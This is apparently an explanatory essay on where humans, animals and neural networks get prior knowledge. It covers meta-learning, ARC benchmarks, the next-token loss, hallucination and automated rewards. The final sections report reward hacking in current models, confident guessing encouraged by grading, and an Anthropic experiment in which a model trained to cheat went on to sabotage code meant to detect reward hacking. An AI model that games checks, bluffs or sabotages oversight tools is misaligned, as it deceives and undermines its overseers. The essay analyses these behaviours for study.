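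Other abilities are too narrow to have evolved separately. Our ancestors benefited from being able to tell zebras from tigers, but a network trained only to do that might label everything black and white as a zebra. People can't rely on this shortcut because they also have to distinguish zebras from chessboards and pedestrian crossings.

Supporters of the comparison can cite a well-known study in which a network trained to recognise objects predicted about half of the variation in neural activity in a visual area of monkeys' brains. Elber-Dorozko replies that very different systems can produce such correlations. When two researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple computer chip that ran three video games, they appeared to find a "Donkey Kong transistor", even though nobody had designed a transistor for that game.

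She doesn't dismiss comparisons with networks, and she gives examples of successful models of single abilities, such as a fly's ability to keep track of the direction it is facing. But her argument limits what the chick study can show. If a network scores as well as a chick, then the task can be learned from those images, but the chick may still do it differently, perhaps with the help of innate knowledge that the network doesn't have.

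### Distinguishing an innate prior from fast learning

The most direct evidence for an innate prior is an ability that appears before the relevant experience. The rat pups' first maps are good evidence for this reason. A test at one week old provides much weaker evidence, and so does a test after an hour if a chick can receive 36,000 images in that time. Researchers have reported that chicks raised with a single object understand that hidden objects continue to exist, which is one of the expectations in Spelke's core knowledge. To decide whether this understanding is innate, they need to know whether the chicks had ever seen anything disappear behind something else and reappear.

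Cross-fostering offers another kind of evidence because it separates inheritance from upbringing. The fostered deer mice did not dig burrows like those of their foster mothers, which suggests that they inherited their way of digging rather than learned it.

Even when an animal needs experience, it may learn some patterns much more easily than others. Suppose researchers raise one group of chicks with objects that keep their shape as they turn, and another with objects that change shape in an equally regular way. A fast general-purpose learner should learn about both kinds. If the chicks could learn only about the first, this would suggest an innate expectation that objects keep their shape. In a more demanding test, researchers would raise chicks with hidden objects that always reappear somewhere else. If the chicks still searched where an object had disappeared, they could not have learned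 to do so from what they had seen.

Artificial networks allow cleaner tests, because researchers can examine them before any learning and change one part at a time. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths of their digit network, it lost its innate ability but still learned much faster than an ordinary network. The innate ability therefore depended on how the strengths were arranged, while their overall distribution was enough to speed up learning. One reviewer suggested evolving Midler and Vazquez's networks on several tasks and then measuring how fast they learn a particular one. Testing them on an unrelated task as well would help to show what they had inherited. If they also learned that task quickly, evolution would have made them better learners in general, but if the advantage disappeared, they would have inherited a bias towards the kind of problem their ancestors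 faced.

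## Where machine learning systems get their prior knowledge

A colt can walk soon after birth because natural selection acted on its ancestors for millions of years. A neural network has no evolutionary history and normally starts with random parameters, so any knowledge it has before training on a task has to come from its designers or from data it has already processed.

### Why every learner needs a prior

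Many people would continue the sequence 1, 2, 4 with 8, because each number is double the one before. But 7 fits just as well if the rule is to add 1, then 2, then 3. Both rules are simple, and both account perfectly for the three numbers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the problem exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{double}\mid 1,2,4)}{P(\text{add}\mid 1,2,4)} = \frac{P(1,2,4\mid \text{double})}{P(1,2,4\mid \text{add})}\times\frac{P(\text{double})}{P(\text{add})}$$

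The left side compares how probable the two rules are after somebody has seen the numbers, and the last fraction compares how probable they were before. If the sequence starts at 1, each rule produces 1, 2, 4 with certainty, so the middle fraction is 1. A person who initially thought doubling was three times as likely as adding will still think so. A fourth number would rule out at least one of the two rules, but infinitely many others would still fit.

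Suppose an island has four kinds of mushroom, each either edible or poisonous, which allows 16 possible islands. A visitor learns about three kinds and has to guess the fourth. Only two of the 16 islands fit what he has learned, and the fourth kind is edible on one and poisonous on the other, so any method he uses will be right on one and wrong on the other. This holds whatever he learns about the first three kinds. Across all 16 islands, he is therefore right half the time, no better than if he tossed a coin. In 1996 David Wolpert proved a much more general result, one of several known as no-free-lunch theorems.

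For problems with two possible labels, the theorem is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \mathrm{acc}(A,f,D) = \frac{1}{2}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all possible ways to label the inputs, $A$ is any learning method, $D$ is the set of inputs whose labels the learner has seen, and $\mathrm{acc}$ is the accuracy on inputs outside $D$. Every method has an accuracy of 50% on these unseen inputs when averaged over all possible labellings.

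Researchers often cite such theorems as a reason to design a special learner for each kind of problem. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that the average gives equal weight to every labelling, and that almost all labellings have no pattern to learn. They measure pattern by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A random string of ones and zeros has a probability of at most $2^{1-k}$ of having a program at least $k$ bits shorter than the string. For $k = 21$ this is less than one in a million, even if the string is a billion bits long.

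Real data have regular patterns. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of many datasets far below the space needed to list them. They also found that networks are biased towards simple patterns. They rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, gave them to networks designed for vision, and still proved that the networks would do well on new cases. Even untrained language models, with random parameters, tended to continue number sequences in simple ways.

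A preference for simplicity is a good answer to people who demand a special learner for every problem, but it is itself a prior, and it helps because the world contains many simple regularities. Simplicity also depends on the programming language used to describe the data. A language with a built-in command for doubling makes 8 the simpler continuation of 1, 2, 4, while one with a command for running totals might favour 7. Translating a program into another language adds at most a fixed length, which hardly matters for a million data points but can matter a great deal for three.

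### Priors in the architecture and the loss

Engineers put some assumptions into a network's architecture, the arrangement of its connections. If a layer connects each of the 10,000 pixels in a small image to each of 10,000 outputs, it has 100 million adjustable weights. A convolutional network instead slides a small filter across the whole image, and a filter covering three pixels by three has only nine weights. This design is based on the assumption that an edge looks the same wherever it appears. A network that learns to detect edges in one corner can detect them anywhere in the image.

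A network can get prior knowledge from another network. MIT EECS's *Guided learning lets "untrainable" neural networks realize their potential* describes a method that trains a network to match the internal representations of a guide network. Even an untrained guide can help, so part of the benefit must come from the guide's structure.

Regularisation, the extra term that engineers often add to a loss, is another way to supply a prior. By Bayes' rule, the most probable parameters $\theta$, given the training data, are those that minimise

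$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\;-\;\log P(\theta)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the labelled examples. The second is the negative log-prior, which is large for parameters that seemed improbable before training. If the prior for each parameter is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the second term becomes $\sum_j \theta_j^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant. Engineers have long used this penalty on large weights, often without interpreting it as a prior.

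Suppose a factory's thermometers have errors that follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one degree, and that each check of a thermometer is uncertain by the same amount. One check suggests that a thermometer reads two degrees too high. The loss alone would give an estimate of two degrees, but adding the log-prior reduces it to one, halfway between the measurement and the factory average of zero. If 99 checks give an average of two degrees, the estimate is 1.98, because the prior matters less when there are more data.

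Other penalties express other prior beliefs. *Neural rhythms as priors of speech computations* gives the example of a penalty that favours models in which most parameters are zero. It also describes building a prior into the parameter values from which training starts.

### Priors from earlier training

Pretraining is one way to set those values. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains why this can produce something like a Bayesian prior. If a network is trained to predict sequences of coin tosses, and each sequence comes from a new coin drawn from a box, then to predict well it has to infer from the first few tosses what kind of coin produced them.

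Suppose a coin drawn from a box lands heads three times in a row. If half the coins in the box are fair and half have two heads, the best prediction is a 94% chance of another head. If only one coin in a hundred has two heads and the rest are fair, the chance is 54%. Two initially identical networks, each trained on tosses from one of these boxes, should learn to make these different predictions from the same three tosses, without further changes to their parameters, because the mix of coins in the training box has become the prior. A real network only approximates the ideal predictor, and it may make large errors on a kind of coin that was not in its box.

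Engineers who pretrain on whatever text they can collect don't choose the prior directly. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to choose a prior first and then transfer it to a network. They worked on language because children learn it from so little data. A modern language model needs between 100,000 and a million times as much data as a child, according to an estimate cited in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025).

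McCoy and Griffiths started with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. One such language consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They generated rules at random from a short list of building blocks, such as repetition and a choice between two options. Rules with few building blocks were more likely, and this distribution over rules was the prior they wanted to transfer.

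They then ran 25,000 rounds of meta-learning, or learning to learn. In each round they drew a language, copied the network, trained the copy on some strings and tested it on others. They used the copy's mistakes to adjust the original's starting parameters so that the next copy would learn that language more easily. The gradient guided every change to the starting parameters, unlike in the evolution experiments of Midler and Vazquez.

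The researchers compared the prior-trained network with a Bayesian program by Yang and Piantadosi that searches explicitly for simple rules. On 56 formal languages, an ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples as the program to reach the same score, while the prior-trained network came close to the program. The program took between a minute and seven days to learn a language, while the prior-trained network never took more than five minutes.

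English was a harder test. On 8.6 million words parents had spoken to their children, the prior-trained network reached a perplexity of 19.66 and an ordinary network 19.75. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each point, so the improvement was tiny. With that much text, a prior adds little. The 2023 preprint of the study reports a larger difference, 51.2 against 57.4, for small networks trained on one thirty-second of the text.

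McCoy and Griffiths also checked whether they had transferred the prior they intended. When they left repetition out of the building blocks, the network became worse at learning formal languages that need it. The results for English were less clear. Networks given the prior were better at predicting a sentence that repeated the previous one, as the researchers had expected, but removing the building block for copying made no difference.

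### Was it a prior?

Goodale and colleagues doubt that the network acquired a preference for simple rules. They made 5,000 formal languages and trained some networks mostly on simple ones and others mostly on complicated ones. If meta-learning transfers the prior, the second group should have generalised worse, but it did equally well. Meta-training on one language could also help as much as training on all 5,000, if that language required something useful, such as counting. The benefit disappeared when they used a type of network that couldn't develop a counter. They conclude that meta-learning gives a network mechanisms it can reuse.

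*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that a prior in the usual Bayesian sense belongs in the objective, like the second term in the formula above, where it keeps restraining learning however long training lasts. Meta-learning changed only the network's starting point. McCoy and Griffiths had trained their network on each new language for just 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues continued the training, the network got better on the strings it had seen and worse on new ones.

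They also criticise the original test because it used only the 25 most frequent strings of each language, many of which the network had already seen. In one language, every string is a run of As followed by an equal number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network scored perfectly on the frequent strings, but it could tell where a string should end only if it had at most 38 As. The Bayesian program had learned the rule and could apply it at any length.

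Stopping training early might act as a prior, because it keeps a network close to its initial weights. Well and colleagues respond that the mathematical support for this idea covers only a simple linear case, and that nothing ensures that a fixed number of passes through the training data is the right number.

They argue convincingly against the word "Bayesian", although they tested only one of the 40 networks that McCoy and Griffiths had published. That network still learned faster than an ordinary one, and going from 16 As to 38 takes more than memorising. It seems to have started with a rough ability to count, which is prior knowledge even if it isn't a Bayesian prior.

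### The argument over building knowledge in

McCoy and Griffiths had to decide which building blocks their languages would contain. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the textbook on reinforcement learning, thinks researchers rely far too much on decisions of this kind. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power have worked best by a large margin. Researchers keep adding human knowledge to their programs, he argues, because it helps within the few years of a typical project, but then computing gets cheaper and a more general method outperforms their programs. His examples include chess and Go.

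In the essay, Sutton also recommends that researchers stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, because he thinks the contents of minds are too complicated for that. He wants them to build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity." Space, objects and agents are also on Spelke's list of the core knowledge with which babies start. Sutton's advice is compatible with her theory, because if babies do have this knowledge, it wasn't designed by hand. Natural selection found it through a very general search that took enormous resources.

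The history of vision and language systems largely supports Sutton's lesson. Goldblum and colleagues describe how neural networks replaced hand-designed features, and how networks for different kinds of data are now converging on one architecture, the transformer. But convolutional networks, which have a built-in assumption about space, were the best available method for years. The lesson also depends on computing power being the main limit. Cheaper computing helps a robot less if it learns from its own falls, because each fall takes time and may break it.

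Large language models only partly fit this argument. Their learning method is general and uses vast amounts of computing power, as the lesson recommends, but their data are full of human knowledge. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* presents the two men's company, Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that instead learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake."

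### Animals and ghosts

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview with Patel that AI researchers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals. His reason was that they don't run evolution but train models to imitate people, using data that people have put on the internet. Simon Willison quotes part of the interview on his blog.

In his post *Animals vs Ghosts*, which MarketNews reproduced, Karpathy called pretraining "our crappy evolution." A network with billions of random parameters has almost no chance of finding a good answer to a hard problem by luck, so it can learn very little from rewards alone. Animals avoid this difficulty because evolution gives them a good start. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain networks on internet documents to reach a point from which reinforcement learning works. Karpathy still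 accepts the bitter lesson, though more as an ideal to pursue than as something engineers will necessarily achieve.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel objected that evolution and pretraining supply different things, because evolution has to fit everything into DNA and so provides a method for finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself. Karpathy agreed that DNA contains learning algorithms and that the compression is remarkable.

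Patel's distinction is useful, but too sharp, because the deer mice that dig their biological parents' style of burrow have inherited more than a way of learning. Still, pretraining provides far more knowledge of specifics than evolution does, since a genome has room only for compact rules, whereas a language model's parameters can hold the names of minor politicians and the plots of forgotten novels. It isn't obvious that a pretrained model is as good as an evolved brain at learning from new experience.

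Models may also acquire human priors indirectly, through text. Hardly anyone writes that a cup stays where somebody left it, but in many stories people go back to the kitchen and find their cup where they left it. A model has to capture this regularity to predict such stories. It can pick up expectations about motives, promises and embarrassment in the same way. Text corresponds to the box in the coin example, and people filled it with the situations they consider worth describing.

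A prior learned from text reflects what people write, which often resembles the world but sometimes doesn't. People leave out much that seems obvious to them, write more about plane crashes than about safe landings, and repeat one another's mistakes. Such a prior is also a poor model of a newborn's mind, because children aren't born knowing a language. In their preprint, McCoy and Griffiths give this as a reason for not using systems like ChatGPT to study how children acquire language.

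### Games without familiar cues

People rarely notice how much they rely on prior knowledge, because they can't switch it off. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues worked around this by making versions of a video game that looked or behaved differently but had the same underlying structure. The player had to climb ladders, avoid spikes and an angry pink creature, fetch a key and reach a door, but nobody told the players what the goal was. A different group of 120 people played each version.

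| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 |
| Platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 |
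| All visual cues about objects masked | 20 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did so. With all the cues masked, players moved almost at random and died about 40 times on average, compared with about three in the original. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25. Turning the game on its side or reversing the arrow keys did much less harm, increasing the completion time to about three minutes.

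General assumptions helped the players more than specific ones. Knowing what a key is for saved them less time than assuming that things that stand out are worth visiting, or that things that look alike behave alike. Dubey and colleagues suggest that babies acquire the most useful assumptions earliest. Their ranking fits this, but it has only a few items. The experiment doesn't show which assumptions are innate, since every player was old enough to have learned all of them.

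Strong priors can also mislead. In a simple game with a robot and a princess, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and missed the rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

The comparison with machines is now mainly of historical interest. The full-sized game was too hard for the learners of the time, so the comparison used a smaller one. People needed about 3,000 key presses with familiar pictures and 6,500 without them, while a reinforcement learner with a reward for curiosity needed about four million either way. The learner started with random parameters, so it had no prior knowledge of what a ladder was, even with familiar pictures. The only change that slowed it down was making similar things look different, which nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to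 its convolutional architecture, which is designed to treat similar-looking patches similarly.

### A test designed around priors

If prior knowledge can make a game ten times quicker for a person, a score on the game is a poor measure of how well the player learns. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, applied this criticism to AI in general in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that developers can get a system to any level of skill by giving it unlimited prior knowledge or unlimited training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, which is evidence that she can learn other things. A chess program may have got its skill from its programmers or from millions of games, so its skill is no evidence of a wider ability.

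Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. To measure it, he designed a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape, or to move an object until it touches a wall.

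The design controls for prior knowledge by stating what the puzzles assume. They are supposed to need only knowledge close to what humans have innately, such as objects, goals, counting and basic geometry. They don't require language or facts about the world. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the test puzzles are kept from the developers, which makes it harder to prepare for individual puzzles.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, has since released harder versions. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with interactive environments that, much like Dubey's games, come without instructions. Humans can solve all of these environments. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI score at the test's release in March 2026 was 0.50%. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that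 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

These results make it hard to maintain that systems built on neural networks can't acquire the concepts of object, number and goal that the puzzles require, but they don't show how the systems acquired them. A model might have learned about objects from stories, pictures, rewards in post-training or practice on thousands of similar puzzles. ARC limits the knowledge its puzzles require but can't control what else a solver has learned. Chollet's complaint about skill gained through extensive training therefore applies to his own test as well, since a high score doesn't show how much experience the solver needed to reach it.

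It applies to the human scores too, though to a lesser extent. Adults who solve an unfamiliar game have had decades of practice with objects, and many have played other games. Repeating Dubey's experiment with current models would give more direct evidence about their priors. If replacing keys and ladders with plain blocks slowed a model as much as it slowed people, the model would probably be relying on similar knowledge.

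The models behind the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores also differed in training and computing power, so better priors are only one possible cause. Scores depend on the harness too. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and on the same day it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps available as it works. The extra 37 points needn't reflect any knowledge about the games. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models.

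## Prediction and test scores as training objectives

Engineers can pretrain a language model on trillions of words because nobody has to label them. The model predicts how a document continues, and the document shows whether the prediction was good. A computer can also check automatically whether a program passes its tests or whether the answer to a sum is right. Objectives like these take very little computation, and they don't require engineers to make a judgment like the hospital's about how bad a missed tumour is. But they are still proxies, and each one affects how the models trained on it behave.

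### The next-token loss

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of $T$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_T$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $p_\theta(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigned to the actual next token given all the tokens before it. The formula uses the same negative logarithm as the scan classifier, with the next token in place of the doctor's label.

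The loss favours probable text, whether or not it is true. Suppose 70% of writers who begin a sentence with "Frankenstein is the name of the" continue with "scientist", which is correct, and 30% with "monster". A model that gives these words probabilities of 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61 on that word. A model that gives "scientist" 99% and "monster" 1% is more accurate about the novel, but its average loss is 1.39, so training moves the predicted probabilities towards 70% and 30%.

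A model can usually use the rest of a document to predict the next word. For example, it can learn that literary critics call Frankenstein a "scientist" and that advertisements for Halloween costumes call him a "monster", so knowing the truth often helps with prediction. But after a careless opening, predicting a careless continuation still gives a lower loss. The loss doesn't measure usefulness either, since the likeliest text after a complaint on a customer forum may be another complaint.

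### Likely and unlikely answers

If training favours probable text, a model might do worse on tasks whose correct answer is improbable. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Embers of Autoregression*. (Autoregression means predicting each word from those before it.) They borrowed their approach from biology, where the problems an animal has to solve help to predict its abilities. For example, Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds every year and have to find them months later, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried food.

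One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The procedure is mechanical, so it shouldn't matter whether the hidden message is an ordinary sentence or a strange one. It mattered a great deal to GPT-4, the strongest model they tested:

| Task | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | 51% (likely answer) | 13% (unlikely answer) |
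| Reversing a list of words | 97% (likely answer) | 53% (unlikely answer) |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% (likely input) | 11% (unlikely input) |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a children's word game | 42% (common rules) | 23% (rare rules) |

A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded one sentence encoded with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." Given the same sentence encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English and starts with the right letter, but otherwise has little in common with the original message.

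A year later OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on a preview version in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). The preview did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. It also used more tokens to reach unlikely answers.

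Rare versions of a task were no longer much of a problem for the model. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for the usual first letter. But when McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with the letter i, the model was clearly better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. They expected this mixture because the model's training added reinforcement learning to next-word prediction rather than replacing it.

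### Unfamiliar tasks in 2026

Both of those models are now old. More recent tests mostly vary how familiar a task is, not how probable its answer is, so they bear on only part of the original claim. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to solve them in obscure programming languages. One, Brainfuck, has only eight commands. Another, Whitespace, ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks. GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, has about 685,000 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 125 labelled Whitespace.

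The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. None solved more than about 11% in any of the obscure languages, and none solved a single problem in Whitespace, even though the researchers supplied the documentation. Providing three worked examples raised scores by less than one percentage point on average. But the inventors of such languages made them hard to use on purpose, and an experienced Python programmer would also struggle to sort a list in Brainfuck. The results therefore do not separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of the languages' difficulty.

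Models scored higher when they could work as programmers do. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let six models edit files, run their code as often as they liked and submit each solution up to three times. Across four of the languages, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. In Whitespace, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0% to 100%.

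The two models often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code instead of writing Brainfuck directly. This let them name things that a Brainfuck programmer has to keep track of unaided. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. The models were still far better in a familiar language, but they had found a way to use one for an unfamiliar task. Weaker models didn't find this method reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems when given a written description of the method, but it solved 64 when given a library of helper code that contained no solutions.

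Models can depend on form even in much simpler tasks. According to *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), one frontier model could count up to 89 items separated by commas but only 19 when a section sign separated the same items. Commas are much more common in text than section signs, which fits McCoy's hypothesis, but the way a model divides unusual symbols into tokens might also explain the difference. The paper also reports that, in 77 models that can run with or without step-by-step reasoning, turning reasoning on multiplied token use by a median of 224, yet the median change in how far a model could count was zero.

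### Invented facts

A language model often produces a plausible falsehood, called a hallucination, when asked for a fact it doesn't have. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

False statements in the training text explain some of these errors, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would make errors even if every sentence in that text were true. Their proof compares writing with a task that should be easier, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this second task after a fashion, since it assigns a probability to every statement. The classifier accepts a statement if its probability is above a certain threshold and rejects it otherwise. If the model can't distinguish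 true birthdays from false ones in this way, some of its probability must be on false ones, and it will sometimes write them. The result is

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The left side is the share of the model's own statements that are errors. The term $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{class}}$ is the share of statements the model misclassifies in a test where half are valid and half are invalid. $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and invalid statements, and their ratio is tiny for birthdays because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. The last term, $\delta$, measures how miscalibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain.

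The proof relies on pretraining to keep $\delta$ small. If a model systematically gave too much probability to the statements it considers likely, scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss, and training tends to make such easy improvements. Measurements of GPT-4 support this. On multiple-choice questions, it was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

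Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. Someone who has seen many butterfly species only once has probably missed many others. Similarly, the number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many never appeared.

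Hallucination isn't inevitable. A program that consults a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise says "I don't know" would never invent a birthday, but it would predict text very badly. Kalai and colleagues have shown that a system can't both fit the distribution of text closely and avoid errors about facts it had no way to learn, so those errors have to be prevented in post-training.

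### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues think post-training often fails at this job because of how researchers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. A model that is 20% sure of an answer gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both reliably answer the same 60 correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing the right answer to each of the others. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on all 40, gets 8 right and scores 68, so it ranks higher even though it confidently gives 32 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty, while the tenth gave at most partial credit.

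Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for errors. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing with 20% confidence has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. On the test of 100 questions, the model that abstains still scores 60, while the one that guesses drops to 36. To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the penalty has to be $t/(1-t)$, which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want every question to include its threshold, and they want the penalties in the main benchmarks, not just in special hallucination tests that few developers try to do well on.

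The arithmetic is correct, but the repair could still fail. A model can follow the rule only if its confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is right half the time when its confidence is 90% will still guess when the threshold is 75%. Training with penalties should correct some of this overconfidence, but announcing them in a test would not. People also rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a model could learn to be careful when the instructions mention a penalty and to guess the rest of the time.

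Choosing the threshold also raises the hospital's problem again. Kalai and colleagues say the penalty for a mistake should ideally reflect the harm it is likely to do, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the question and who is asking. They would accept arbitrary thresholds as long as everyone knows them. They also concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude, since a biography with one wrong date is much better than one with ten.

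The weakest part of the argument is the claim that public benchmarks are to blame. Developers choose their own training rewards, and they could penalise errors today if they were willing to do worse on leaderboards. Counting benchmarks shows that this would lower their scores, but not how much of the bluffing in current models comes from a wish to avoid lower scores.

### Rewards from automatic checkers

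The step from a graded test to a training objective is short. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a program grades each attempt and the grade is the reward:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is the model's attempt at it, and $c(x,y)$ is 1 if the checker accepts the attempt and 0 if it doesn't. For a mathematics problem, the checker may compare the final number with a stored answer. For a programming problem, it runs a set of tests. In a common version of the method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the optimiser raises the probability of those that score above their average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.

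A test-score objective does not reward text for being probable, and a model trained on it can discover solutions that nobody has written down. It is also closer than the next-token loss to what a programmer wants. But tests cover only what their author thought to check. If a company wants a program that sorts its customers by name, and the tests contain only English names, a program that misplaces Ångström and Özil will still pass. The tests also don't measure whether another programmer could understand the code.

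Gaps like this do the most damage when the task is hard. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem 1,000 times. In 950 attempts it tries to solve the problem, and 2% of these pass, or 19. In the other 50 it takes a shortcut that satisfies the checker without solving the problem, and 80% of these pass, or 40. About two-thirds of the rewarded attempts are then shortcuts, although the model took one only 5% of the time, and training will make them more common. If real attempts also passed 80% of the time, the shortcut would have no advantage. Stopping training on problems that a model can't yet solve might therefore reduce reward hacking, but those are often the problems engineers most want it to learn to solve.

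A checker can also be too strict. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 real problems from public Python projects. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. The proportion is probably lower among the other problems, which models failed less often, but 82 problems are already 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

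If a test that rejects correct solutions were used as a training reward, the optimiser would make those solutions less likely. The model could improve its score only by learning what whoever wrote the test happened to expect.

### Reward hacking in current models

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that reward hacking can make a model's ability hard to quantify. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In June 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

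METR considered neither estimate robust, and the higher one is far beyond the tasks METR can measure reliably. Still, the higher estimate is about 24 times the lower one, and they differ only in how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. The lower estimate is more informative for someone who wants the work done, because the higher one mostly shows how often the model could have fooled the scoring if nobody had checked how it got its result.

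A model that learns to cheat on programming tasks may also start to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported on a model that they had deliberately allowed to learn reward hacking. They added documents describing such hacks to its training text, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew to be vulnerable. As the model learned to hack, its behaviour also worsened in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and when asked to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

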